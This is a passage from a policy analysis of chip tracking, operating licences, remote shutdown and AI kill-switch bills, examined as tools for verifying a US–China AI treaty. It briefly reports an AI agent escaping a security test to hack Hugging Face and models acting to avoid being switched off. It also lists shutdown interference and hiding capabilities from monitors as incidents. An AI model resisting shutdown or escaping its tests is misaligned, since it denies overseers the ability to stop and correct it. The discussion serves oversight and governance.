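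Another provision would deal with unresponsive chips better than a list of serial numbers alone does. Within a year, the Commerce Department would have to issue a rule on reporting to BIS any evidence of tampering, and any case in which a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is still where it should be after a reasonable time for repairs. A chip that stopped responding would therefore become a matter for the regulator even if nobody knew where it was.

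The Commerce Department would have two years to assess stronger mechanisms and up to two more to require them. It might never require them, because the March text uses "may" where the 2025 text used "shall". Rehman also objects that "periodic" audits need not be random, so a host could move chips before the auditors arrived.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". In an earlier letter, the association and other trade bodies had asked for a full review of technical feasibility before any legislation. Supporters call this circular, because the industry resists deploying the technology and then cites the lack of deployment as a reason to doubt it. They also point to working prototypes on H100 chips. Transformer describes another worry, that foreign customers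 who distrust tracked chips may buy from Huawei instead, which would leave fewer American chips to track.

Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who has designed chips, says that Nvidia takes a different view in private. In an interview that MIT Technology Review published on 12 November 2026, he said that the company's representatives had answered the technical requirements with "yeah, of course we can do this". He added that they never put anything in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's questions, according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026). His account is one side's memory of private talks, and as a cosponsor he wants the bill to pass.

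Nvidia's later conduct makes it more believable. On 30 November the company said it would require cloud firms outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. Nvidia says the software already covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips. Voltgrid News reports that Nvidia gave no starting date and did not say which chip models the requirement covers. It also reports that, according to Nvidia, the software supports attestation only on the two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Any system that relied on the software could therefore leave out millions of older chips.

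The Chip Security Act's best chance of becoming law this year is as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress almost always passes. By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026). The Chip Security Act is one of three chip bills that senators have considered adding. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for a group of bills restricting chip sales to China that committee members want in the defence bill (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). The final text had not yet been released. The R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2*, which opposes the Act, argues that trying to pass it through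 the defence bill has stifled debate about it.

### Tracking in one direction

If the Act passes, Washington will learn more about where exported American chips are, but Beijing will learn nothing new about American AI, because the Act covers only exports and leaves out chips in American data centres. It also leaves out chips that Chinese companies design and make at home. China has not agreed to any of these measures. When senators moved in July to put the three bills into the defence act, Beijing denounced the plan as a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

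Verifying a treaty would also require different information from enforcing an export control. Under an export control, a restricted chip in China is itself the violation, so the regulator only has to establish that the chip is not in China. Under a treaty, chips in China would be legal and declared, and the United States would want to know whether they had stayed in place and what they were computing. China would want to know the same about chips in the United States. Each government would need landmarks near the other's data centres, a reason to trust the landmarks' measurements, and access to the reports, none of which the Act provides for.

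It could still be useful practice. Avellar argues that export controls offer a chance to test verification methods that might later support an international agreement. Engineers would learn, for example, how often chips fail to respond even when nobody has cheated, an error rate that treaty inspectors would need to know. The March text would also let the Commerce Department keep a record of the location and user of every exported advanced chip. Rehman wants this to be compulsory because the records could help verify a treaty later. They would give Washington the beginnings of a register of declared chips, but the register would leave out Chinese-made chips, and China would have no particular reason to believe the records.

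### Why supporters say it is not a kill switch

Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia in 2025 over claims that its chips could be tracked and shut down from abroad, and Nvidia has publicly rejected kill switches. Supporters of the Chip Security Act reply that tracking and shutdown are separate functions. According to the paper *The Chip Security Act*, a ping-based check only measures how long a signal takes to travel. It reveals nothing about the models or data on a chip and can't slow the chip or turn it off, so a chip smuggled to Shenzhen would work as before. The owner would install the check as a software update and keep control of it. The location data would stay with companies unless they found credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

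This is right about ping-based checks. They are an override channel because they let an outsider query a chip, but they cannot stop the chip. The supporters' legal claim that the bill forbids kill switches is weaker. The clause they quote says only that nobody may construe the Act as requiring a mechanism that hinders a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", which does not necessarily ban such mechanisms. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* is closer to the supporters' reading. It describes the 2025 draft as prohibiting features that could disable a chip without due process, but also notes that the draft postponed a decision on more invasive measures, such as slowing chips down, until after a feasibility study.

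Foster's own plans go further than the Act. In 2025 he told Reuters that he wanted rules to track chips and to prevent unlicensed chips from starting up, but the Act took up only the tracking. In November 2026 he said that he would introduce a stricter bill in the new year, under which an advanced chip would need a licence to operate and would have to pass a check before it could connect. A foreign buyer who accepted the supporters' case about location checks could still expect the next law to include a switch.

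## Remote shutdown and operating licences in chips

Under Foster's planned operating licence, a chip would stop running when its licence expired, whereas the kill switch most people imagine stops a chip only when someone with the right key orders it to. Engineers call the licence design a deadman's switch, after the handle that a train driver has to hold down to keep the brakes off.

### When no message arrives

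Remote shutdown switches and operating licences do much the same job while messages reach the chip. If communication fails, a chip with an ordinary switch keeps running, but a chip with a licence stops when the licence expires.

Under a treaty, the host may cut off communication with its chips. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, chose a deadman's switch because nobody can reliably send a stop signal to a shielded, disconnected chip in an unknown place. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, call an expiring licence the only reliable kind of remote off-switch, since the owner controls what reaches the chip and can block an order to stop. That seems right for any owner who wants to keep running the chip. A chip could also accept orders to stop. These are useful when the owner cooperates, as a company might if its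 model has begun to misbehave, because they take effect at once, without waiting for a licence to expire.

Unlike a chip with an ordinary off switch, a licensed chip eventually stops if the authority's server crashes or an official forgets a renewal. Petrie therefore suggests licences that last for days, which leaves time to restore contact by satellite or deliver new licences on a storage device. If someone destroyed every copy of the keys that sign licences, the chips would never run again, so Petrie recommends keeping backups in several places. In this design a chip's allowance also starts at zero whenever the power comes on, so a data centre recovering from a blackout would need new licences before it could compute anything. Under a treaty, those licences might have to come from abroad.

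An ordinary shutdown switch does little harm by accident but is unreliable against a hostile host. A licence is more reliable, but an outage can stop chips that are being used legitimately. A shorter licence leaves less time to cheat but makes such accidental shutdowns more likely. In the example of countries A and B, a one-day licence would interrupt a forbidden training run, but any outage longer than a day would stop all 100,000 declared chips. With a thirty-day licence, the chips would keep running through almost any outage, but B would have plenty of time to cheat.

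Slowing a chip down instead of stopping it would make mistakes less harmful. Ansari describes a RAND Corporation scheme in which a chip without a valid licence drops to 1 per cent of its normal performance. B's declared chips would then take about 290 days to reach the training cap instead of 2.9, but a business that depended on them would be little better off than if they had stopped completely.

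Ma, Forzani and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, propose circuits that would restrict a chip's use of its own fast memory in steps instead of shutting the chip down. They object that a full shutdown also halts harmless work on the same chip and creates a single point of failure. When they simulated Nvidia's A100 chip and cut one of these memory resources to an eighth, performance fell by up to 80 per cent and settled at the new level in well under a thousandth of a second. They simulated running language models, not training them, so the figure may not hold for training. If it did, B's forbidden run would take about two weeks, which would give diplomats some time but wouldn't prevent the run. Ma and colleagues leave open what would trigger the slowdown. If it were a signed message from an outside authority, the owner might be able to block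 it, as with any other order.

### From one security module to thousands of locks

*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed putting a hardened security module on every high-performance AI chip made for data centres. The module would check that the chip had up-to-date, approved firmware and, where the rules required one, a current licence from the manufacturer or a regulator. If either check failed, the module would block the chip from operating.

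CNAS argued that much of the technology was already widely used. Apple uses similar mechanisms to keep unauthorised apps off iPhones, and Google uses them to check remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. CNAS also said the scheme needed no secret monitoring or insecure "back doors". But it conceded that commercial versions are not usually built to resist a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware. It estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to fix this, and somebody would still have to track who owned the chips and inspect some of them. Its immediate aim was to enforce American export controls, and it left international agreements for later.

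RAND calls much the same idea offline licensing. The chip can check its licence without contacting anyone, so a data centre with no internet connection could still take part. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) notes that someone could deliver renewals by hand. It also warns that chips already in circulation would stay outside any such scheme for a long time.

A licence can expire after a set amount of work instead of on a set date. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes licences as temporary passwords that each unlock a set number of operations or memory transfers. In the example, a licence for 3.5 × 10^19 operations would keep one of B's chips busy for a day. If the chip sat idle, it would keep its allowance, so A would know how much more work the chip could do but not when it would stop. The amount of work is more useful to know for a treaty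 that caps training.

James Petrie's first version, in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024), needed only new firmware. Existing chips could support it within a year if they had three fairly common security features, and Nvidia's public documentation suggested that the H100 had them. Petrie acknowledges that the system would be open to physical attack without hardware changes. This weakness is more serious against a treaty partner than against smugglers.

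*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) applies the idea to international control. Governments or an international body could refuse to renew licences for chips already sold, halting large-scale AI development on them. The paper compares this to a pause button. Manufacturers would first have to build the feature in, probably to comply with a law or treaty, and the authority would have to guard against forged licences.

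Petrie's 2025 design is an attempt to make the lock much stronger. It spreads thousands of small "security blocks" across the chip, each of which controls some minor but necessary function, such as directing data one way or another. A renewal goes as follows:

1. The block generates a random number and sends it to the authority, probably through the chip's owner.
2. If the authority approves, it signs a licence that is valid only for that number.
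3. The block checks the signature against a public key wired into its circuits, then adds to its stored allowance.
4. Each operation uses up some of the allowance, and at zero the block's function stops.

As in attestation, the fresh random number prevents anyone from reusing an old message. The block holds no secret key to extract. A chip with many faulty parts is useless, so an owner who wanted to run it without permission would have to bypass most of the blocks without damaging the circuits beside them. Petrie estimates that 10,000 blocks would take up about half a per cent of an H100's area.

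One of Petrie's calculations assumes 1,000 blocks per chip and two licences per block per day, or 200 million licences a day for B's declared chips. A computer could sign that many, but officials could not review each one, so the authority's machines would have to renew everything automatically until someone told them not to. To the officials running it, the system would feel like an ordinary off-switch, except that the owner of the chips couldn't block the decision.

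Petrie's main threat model is a covert private project with about a billion dollars. Petrie's "ambitious" threat model, in which a state openly tries to unlock chips in its possession, matters most for a treaty.

### Rules that several governments sign

Petrie and colleagues' 2025 report is the first of three on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, which they wrote for ARIA, a British government agency that funds speculative research. It is the source of the "guarantee processor" in Ansari's list. The processor would sit between the AI chip and everything outside it, in an enclosure that would wipe the chip's secret keys if anyone tried to break in. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) covers hardware built into new chips, hardware added to existing ones, and changes to firmware alone.

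The design would be open source, so each government could read the code, question the design decisions and take sample devices apart to check whether they matched the documents. This addresses the problem of having to trust a rival's manufacturer, but it would take a great deal of work because governments would also have to monitor the factories.

FlexHEG could support an operating licence, but it could also enforce a rule, such as A and B's training cap, without anyone making a decision at the time. Each processor would count its chip's operations and attach a signed receipt to the results it passed on. The next chip would add its own count to give a running total for the group, and the processors would block the run when the total reached the cap. Enforcement would not depend on B reporting the run to A or on A detecting it.

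Someone has to be able to update the chips' rules as AI changes. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a basic version in which every major state in the agreement must sign each update, and an update lasts for a limited time, such as three months. If the states can't agree on the next one, all their chips lock. To prevent this, the paper suggests letting a majority, or even one state, extend the existing rules. In an agreement between only two states, a majority means both. If one signature is enough, either state could, as the paper notes, agree to stricter rules in public and secretly extend the old ones for some of its own chips. If both must sign, either state can stop the other's chips by refusing, though its own would stop too.

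Petrie and colleagues propose a "baseline ruleset" that would always allow some computing, even during a lockdown, such as work on small clusters or with models already approved as safe. They admit that this would be very hard to build, partly because nobody could reliably correct a mistake in it later.

Another proposal, "binding commitments", comes closest to a pure commitment device. The owner of some chips would place them under a rule that it could not remove for a fixed period, and others could verify that it had done so. This resembles Schelling's ruined island more than a hostage, since the rival gets no switch to use for extortion. Two states could take turns committing part of their chips, like the donors who split their gifts to the Red Cross. If each promised to renew well before its commitment expired, a missed renewal would give the other some warning. If engineers could make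 the hardware trustworthy, this would be a better way for rivals to bind themselves than exchanging kill switches.

Petrie and colleagues think that some version of FlexHEG is feasible, but that strong physical security and sophisticated verification could take several years to develop. The concept's originator, David Dalrymple, had imagined chips that enforced agreed rules by themselves and reported to nobody. He and his coauthors concluded that this was probably infeasible, at least at first, and that early versions would need occasional inspections. Some rules would also be impossible to check on a chip because, for example, a search for flaws in a computer system looks the same whether the user means to repair or exploit them.

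Even if enforcement worked, it might make a treaty less stable. *International Security Applications* tests this with a simple model of two rivals. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each. Winning an AI race is worth W, losing it is worth nothing, and an uncontrolled race ends in catastrophe for both with probability d. A state that breaks the agreement first wins the race, if there is no catastrophe, with probability p. Neither state gains by breaking the agreement as long as

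W(1 − d)p < 1

If W, the value of winning, is 1.5 and d is 10 per cent, the agreement holds if p is below 0.74. If W is 2, p has to be below 0.56.

If a treaty relies on verification alone, a state that catches its rival cheating can respond immediately with its own unrestricted chips, which keeps p close to one half. A state that had secretly bypassed rules enforced by the chips, by contrast, would be racing against a rival whose chips were still locked. The paper concludes that verification alone would probably be more stable, but that unrestricted chips would also let a verification treaty collapse into a very fast race.

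The numbers are only illustrative, and the model favours stability by assuming that losing the race is no better than catastrophe. If a peaceful defeat were worth 0.3, the first limit on p would drop from 0.74 to 0.68. The comparison between the two kinds of treaty depends on how quickly the honest side could unlock its own chips, not on the exact figures.

### MIRI's draft agreement

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that believes superintelligent AI would probably cause human extinction, has drafted a treaty that includes remote shutdown. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) contains the full text and a commentary. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval for those above 10^22. Within 120 days, each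 country would have to move every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips into declared facilities, where other parties could verify its use continuously.

Under Article VII, this verification may include inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and reruns of declared work. It may also include mechanisms on the chips themselves, including remote deactivation that would "allow the Executive Council to disable chips if compliance cannot be verified".

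Under this clause, a country that shut out the inspectors could lose the use of its chips without proof of a breach, simply because no one could tell what the chips were doing. The clause permits remote deactivation but does not require it, so the coalition could operate without it.

The Executive Council would initially consist of the United States and China, and would make all its "proactive" decisions by consensus. Disabling chips seems clearly proactive. If so, the United States could not switch off Chinese chips through the Council unless China agreed, and the clause would be useful mainly against third countries or companies that had defied their own government.

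The fallback is on-site shutdown. If the coalition's technical body judges that current methods can't provide enough assurance, the operator must power the hardware down, and inspectors or another approved method must continually verify that it stays off. Each Council member can veto the technical body's decisions, so China or the United States could block a shutdown too. But a country that used its veto to keep unverifiable chips running would signal that it had something to hide, or at least valued those chips more than the agreement.

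The veto has the opposite effect on training runs between the two thresholds. These can begin only after American and Chinese inspectors at the site have both approved in writing. A refusal therefore protects the country that is suspicious, whereas a refusal in the Council protects the country under suspicion, because chips keep running until the Council acts. The effect of a veto depends on what the treaty says happens when members disagree. An operating licence that needed both countries' signatures would extend the training rule to all computing, making it much more powerful than the Council's off-switch and much harder to accept.

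Scher and colleagues don't think remote control is ready. They write that current technology probably has weaknesses that would let owners bypass monitoring, so inspectors would have to stay on site or the chips would have to stay off until something better existed. They rely on CNAS's estimate that mechanisms that could withstand a state cheating in secret would take two to five years to develop, and in late 2025 they knew of no significant progress since CNAS published it.

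Powering chips off in front of inspectors has the great advantage of needing no new technology, but the host keeps working chips and could expel the inspectors and turn the chips back on. A lapsed licence would be valuable then, because the chips would lack permission to run even with the power on.

### How much time a shutdown saves

Before a state can stop a violation, it has to detect it, decide what to do and carry out the decision. Remote shutdown speeds up only the last step. It could save a lot of time there, since economic sanctions may take months to have any effect and a strike on a data centre could start a war, but it helps little if the state is slow to detect the violation or decide what to do.

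If A needs a day to detect B's 2.9-day run and the two governments argue about the evidence for a week, B finishes long before anyone uses the switch. Stopping the chips afterwards wouldn't erase the model, because B could have copied the weights to other machines.

MIRI's limit is ten times lower than the cap in the example, and the same chips would reach it in about seven hours. A one-day licence would expire too late to prevent this, and Petrie's licences of several days would expire well after that. Only a rule that the chip enforces by itself or mandatory approval before the run begins would help at that speed.

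A licence makes the decision easier in one respect, because A only has to decline to renew it. But B would regard a refusal without good evidence as a breach by A. The treaty would have to settle in advance which missing or suspicious reports justified a refusal, who would hear B's appeal, and what B's chips could do in the meantime. The more carefully the treaty protected B against a false accusation, the longer the process would take.

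Both countries might accept a refusal without much argument when chips are reported missing. Suppose B reports that 300 declared chips are missing, and A can't tell whether B has lost them or moved them to a secret site. *International Security Applications* suggests that a state in B's position could let the authority verifiably deny them licences. This would soon make the chips useless if B has hidden them, and would do B no harm if they really are lost.

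### What a demonstration would prove

Schelling's point that a commitment must be visible suggests that the two countries should test the switch before relying on it. A could choose some of B's chips and let their licences lapse. A would learn very little from a distance, because a chip that has stopped computing looks the same as one that has only stopped responding. It would need people or instruments in the room to confirm that the chips had power, were not computing, and started again only after a new licence arrived.

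A could learn a lot about the declared chips by testing a fairly small sample. If B had disabled the mechanism in 1 per cent of them, a random sample of 300 would contain no altered chips only about 5 per cent of the time. A would have to choose the sample itself, and B would have to be unable to swap the chips beforehand. The 5,000 hidden chips would remain untested.

B would also be cooperating in the demonstration, and might let the mechanism work that day while keeping a way to defeat it in a crisis. To check for this, A would need to examine the design and take chips apart, as Petrie and the FlexHEG reports recommend. A successful demonstration would therefore show that the switch worked and that the authority could operate it, but not that it would work against B's will.

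If A holds the power to renew the chips' licences, B may also want A to demonstrate that it could restart the chips promptly after a false alarm, and to show how long a mistaken shutdown would last. Rehearsals on a few hundred chips could test this at little cost.

Petrie and colleagues suggest that if a chip can't run without a licence, a state could show that the chip was idle by proving that nobody had issued one, even if no inspector could visit it. They acknowledge that proving a licence was never issued is much harder than proving that one was. The proof would also depend on how well the chip's lock prevents unlicensed use.

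### What engineers have built

Companies already sell hardware with paid features that a digital licence unlocks. Ansari cites Intel On Demand, which RAND had compared to offline licensing. Intel On Demand shows that a manufacturer can control functions on a chip after selling it, but Intel's customers are not hostile governments with a strategic reason to bypass the licence.

For AI chips, the published evidence is mostly designs and estimates. In July 2025, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis rated controls built into hardware "low" for readiness in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, a rating they reserved for ideas without even a functional prototype. They rated data-centre controls, which include kill switches for chips, "high". Petrie's September 2025 paper estimated the size of the necessary circuits. In April 2026, Ansari still classed embedded off-switches and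 remote disabling as plausible mechanisms with no working prototype.

Ma and colleagues went further in July 2026, when they specified circuits for slowing a chip and measured the effects in a detailed simulator, though they did not make a physical chip. They assumed that an attacker might have physical access to the hardware but could not alter it. The drafters of a treaty could not assume that the country that owned the chips would be unable to alter them.

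## Switches in models and in weapons

Chips that can resist tampering by the government that holds them are years away, but developers can already stop their own models with ordinary software. How useful this would be to a treaty depends on who holds copies of the weights and whose orders the developer follows. The same is true of weapons that run on AI, but an army also has to assume that its enemy will look for the switch.

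### Services and files

Most people use the leading models as a service. They send questions to the model and receive answers, while the weights stay on machines that the developer owns or rents. To stop the model, the developer can close one account, refuse every request or shut down the programs that run it. Nicolas Papernot, a computer security specialist at the University of Toronto, told AFP for RTL Today's *Debate over potential dangers* (2026) that whoever deployed an AI agent can stop it by denying it computing power. If a cloud company hosts the model, the developer may need that company's help, but it can usually rely on a contract to get it.

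None of this works on a copy that someone else runs. When a developer releases an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights and run them on their own machines. Those machines never have to contact the developer, so a stop order cannot reach them. The developer can take down the original file and withdraw the licence, which might persuade law-abiding companies to stop, but copies already downloaded will still work.

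Stolen weights are worse, because the developer may not know about the theft, let alone where the weights are. They would also cause disputes under a treaty. Suppose country B shuts down a forbidden model and the same model later turns up on machines in a third country. Country A would struggle to tell whether B's developer had lost the weights or B's government had moved them.

Copying a model is also far easier than training one. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and can be copied over a 10-gigabit connection in about 13 minutes. It would fit in the memory of 13 Nvidia H100 chips, though running it well would take a few more. MIRI's draft treaty would allow clusters of up to 16 such chips outside declared facilities. B's 5,000 hidden chips would need about 58 days to train a model at the cap in the earlier example, but at 16 chips per copy they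 could run about 300 copies of a finished model immediately.

Papernot gives the example of an AI used to spread a computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. Defenders would have to interrupt all the copies at the same time, "device by device by device". Hussein Abbass, a computer scientist at the University of New South Wales, similarly considers an emergency shutdown practical for a centralised system that its operator fully controls, but much harder once AI programs have permission to act on other machines, according to RTL Today.

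A developer could encrypt the weights so that they run only on approved chips with a current key. This switch would in effect be an operating licence, and its security would depend on the chip that enforced it. It would not affect weights that developers have already published. A switch that relies on the model to comply is weaker still, since, as Semafor noted, models have already acted to avoid being switched off.

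### The AI Kill Switch Act

The kill switches that American politicians proposed in 2026 apply mainly to services. The proposal with the most detailed public terms is H.R. 9917, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Representatives Ted Lieu (D-California) and Nathaniel Moran (R-Texas) introduced on 23 July.

The bill covers AI systems whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at American cloud prices. It applies only to companies that offer such a system to others through an interface or a hosted service and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. These companies would have to be able to stop the model's inference, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. They would have 15 days to report an incident to the Department of Homeland Security.

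The department could then order the company to act, after consulting the Commerce Department and the Director of National Intelligence. An incident could be unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of damage. It could also be interference with a shutdown, a model hiding its abilities or actions from a monitor, or a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that neither its developer nor its operator intended. Lieu describes the response as graduated, with a shutdown only as a last resort. The text requires the order to be proportionate, but the department only has to consider a graduated scale when it writes the rules.

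The company would have to carry out an order as soon as practicable, preserve the weights, warn users and confirm that it had complied. The department would then have to verify compliance through an audit, an inspection, the system's own data or another forensic review. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force in the meantime, and the request would fail if the department did not answer within five days. The company could still appeal to a federal court. Fines could reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violations of the emergency provisions. At the higher rate, 25 days of fines would equal a year's revenue from the model for a company that only just met the revenue test.

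OpenAI had recently disclosed that one of its agents went rogue during a security test and caused a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models (Rozen, *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*, 2026). The bill fits that incident badly because it excludes incidents during structured testing, and the breach began inside a test of a model that OpenAI had not released (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026). A lawyer might reply that the exclusion no longer applied once the agent got out, because the bill defines red-teaming, one kind of structured testing, as taking place in a controlled environment. The draft on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, about a week before OpenAI's disclosure, so its drafters may not have had this kind of incident in mind.

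In August Lieu argued that the bill was urgent because advanced closed-weight models, whose developers keep the weights private, were already hacking other companies (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, 2026). The bill would have only a partial effect on open-weight models. A large cloud company that earned enough from hosting one might have to stop, but someone who had downloaded the weights would be unaffected. The department would review its definitions every year and would have to consider how developers make their weights available. It could therefore bring more companies under the law, but no definition would let it stop a copy on a private machine.

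In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. House Democrats elected Lieu chair of their caucus on 18 November, and he wants Congress to pass the bill before its term ends in early January, Broadband Breakfast reports. Otherwise the bill will lapse and he will have to reintroduce it in the next House, which Democrats will control.

### The Senate, California and Britain

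Feldgoise and colleagues also cite a second House bill, from Tom Kean, a New Jersey Republican, and Senate bill 5417, which is probably the AI Emergency Button Act. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, tried to pass that act by unanimous consent on 16 September. It would require a kill switch in any advanced model sold in the United States, but the companies would decide when to use it. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected that the mandate was open-ended and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. He proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks instead, which Kennedy rejected as another delay, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026).

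Rand Paul's objection blocks the fast route for John Kennedy's AI kill switch bill, but the Senate can still take it up in the ordinary way. The Washington Examiner's headline, *John Kennedy's AI ‘kill switch’ bill killed by Rand Paul* (Touchberry, 2026), therefore slightly overstates the outcome. Still, the Senate has shown little sign of wanting to take up the bill. The day before Paul's objection, senators were saying that none of the AI bills before them was moving, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*.

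On 18 September, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, issued an executive order to speed up independent oversight of AI and advance the creation of a kill switch. Feldgoise and colleagues count the order among the proposals to require such switches. The order is only a step toward a working switch, and a state governor can't make agreements with China.

The British government rejected calls for a kill switch that same month. The headline of Hale's report, *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (2026), gives the argument that Britain would remain exposed to superintelligent systems built in the United States. This is right about national switches, since a British switch would reach only systems under British control, but it is also quite a good argument for an international agreement.

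Lieu's bill would let a government department order a shutdown, while Kennedy's would leave the decision to the company. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier (2026) warn that lawmakers have left it dangerously unclear who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off and when using it would be justified. A treaty would have to settle these questions between two governments that have little trust in each other.

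### What a rival could learn

If Congress passed Lieu's bill and China adopted an identical law, each government could stop its own companies' models but not the other country's. If Washington suspected Beijing of allowing a forbidden model, it would have to ask Beijing to use the switch.

Most of the incidents in the bill also involve a model doing something its developer did not intend, whereas a government that breaks a treaty usually does so deliberately. If B told a company to train a model above the agreed cap, and the model did what B wanted, B's regulator would have no reason under the law to intervene. The bill never mentions training runs, and it leaves out systems that only an army or an intelligence service uses, because they have no outside customers and earn no revenue. A would worry more about these systems than about a commercial chatbot.

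The department's checks would produce real evidence, but the bill exempts companies' confidential filings from freedom of information laws. The exemption is reasonable for trade secrets, but Beijing would learn only that the department was satisfied. The duty to preserve the weights is also sensible, since investigators will want to examine the model, but it means the company could restart the model in an afternoon. A rival might want proof that the weights were gone, which no one could supply, since deleting one copy of a file does not show that there are no others.

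The fines would not bind a government either. In the earlier example, a forbidden run was worth $10 billion more to B than compliance. At $20 million a day, the fines would take 500 days to reach that sum, and B could decline to impose them or pay the company back.

OpenAI stated in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. If it works as described, this is much faster than any of the operating licences proposed for chips, and fast enough to interrupt a training run that takes days or even hours. The statement is evidence of what OpenAI can do when it wants to, but the main problem is that OpenAI issues the order itself, on machines it controls. A foreign government might notice if a public service goes offline, but it cannot see whether an internal job has stopped or whether the same work has resumed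 somewhere else.

A demonstration in front of foreign inspectors would be better evidence, but it would have the same limits as a test of the switches in chips. A would also learn nothing from it about other copies of the model, and B would still decide whether to use the switch in a real dispute.

The disruption a shutdown would cause makes a promise to use the switch harder to believe. Papernot expects shutdowns to become more disruptive as businesses and public institutions rely on AI for more of their work, because cutting off computing power would also halt all the legitimate uses. A government might accept that disruption to stop a model that was attacking its own power grid, but it would be much more reluctant to accept it in response to a rival's complaint.

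Domestic switches could still help both countries deal with accidents. Neither Washington nor Beijing wants a Chinese model to escape its developer's control, so Washington has less need for proof that Beijing would act. The two governments could use the incident line they agreed on in September to report that a model had escaped and that they had stopped the copies they could reach. This would be easier than arms control because both countries want the same thing. A government also has to be able to stop its own companies before it can promise other countries that it will, so laws like Lieu's may be a precondition for a treaty even though they provide no verification.

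### Weapons that their owners can stop

Governments have already made a similar promise about weapons. The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and published a revised version that November. By late 2024 more than fifty states had endorsed it, though China and Russia had not. Under the declaration, states should have safeguards against failures in military AI, such as the ability to disengage or deactivate a deployed system that behaves in unintended ways.

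The Declaration is not legally binding and provides for no inspections. It calls only for each state to be able to stop its own weapons. An army that can recall its own drone has an off-switch, but not an override channel in the sense used here, because only the operator can use the switch. The understanding on human involvement in military decisions that Bessent described after Shenzhen has the same gap.

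The promise would be hard to verify even if states wanted to verify it. Deactivating a weapon depends on its software, its radio and its crew's orders, and an army can change all of these after inspectors leave. A test on a firing range would show that the weapon can respond to a stop command, but not that the version sent to war still does or that anyone would give the command.

The promise also conflicts with one of the main reasons for buying autonomous weapons, which is that they keep working when the enemy jams their radio links. If a drone carries on after losing contact, its owner cannot recall it while the jamming lasts, but if it lands or turns back, the enemy can defeat it by jamming alone. Chip designers face the same choice, but on a battlefield the wrong choice could lose the battle, so an army will often prefer the drone that carries on.

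### Zittrain's captured tanks

Jonathan Zittrain, a law professor at Harvard, proposed in *The Case for Kill Switches in Military Weaponry* (*Scientific American*, 2014) that someone other than the user be able to disable a weapon. That summer the Islamic State group had captured the Iraqi city of Mosul and a great deal of equipment that the United States had supplied to the Iraqi army, including tanks and armoured vehicles. American aircraft then had to attack forces using American weapons. Zittrain pointed out that owners could already disable a stolen smartphone remotely, and asked why exported weapons, which do far more harm in the wrong hands, should not have something similar.

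Zittrain recognised that a switch might fail when its owner needed it, or go off when it shouldn't, perhaps because an enemy had hacked it. A soldier under fire needs a tank that starts every time, and each extra condition for starting it adds a way for it to fail. The switch also wouldn't work on rifles, mortars and the many older weapons that have no electronics to disable. And a captor who kept the equipment long enough might remove the switch, as with any lock on a machine someone else holds.

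Buyers may object more strongly than soldiers. An exporter that can disable a captured tank can probably disable one the buyer still has, and could threaten to do so in an unrelated dispute. Allies' worries about the F-35 fighter show how much even a suspicion of this can matter. A country with a choice of suppliers might buy from one whose weapons had no switch, much as foreign customers who distrust tracked American chips may turn to Huawei.

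Even so, the case for a switch is much stronger in Mosul than it would be between two rivals. Once a third party has captured the tank, the exporter and the buyer both want it to stop, so the buyer benefits from letting the exporter hold the switch. Stolen weights and smuggled chips are similar, because the rightful owner would want them to stop working. In a treaty between the United States and China, however, the party holding the switch would be the enemy the weapon was meant to fight.

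### Why an army would refuse

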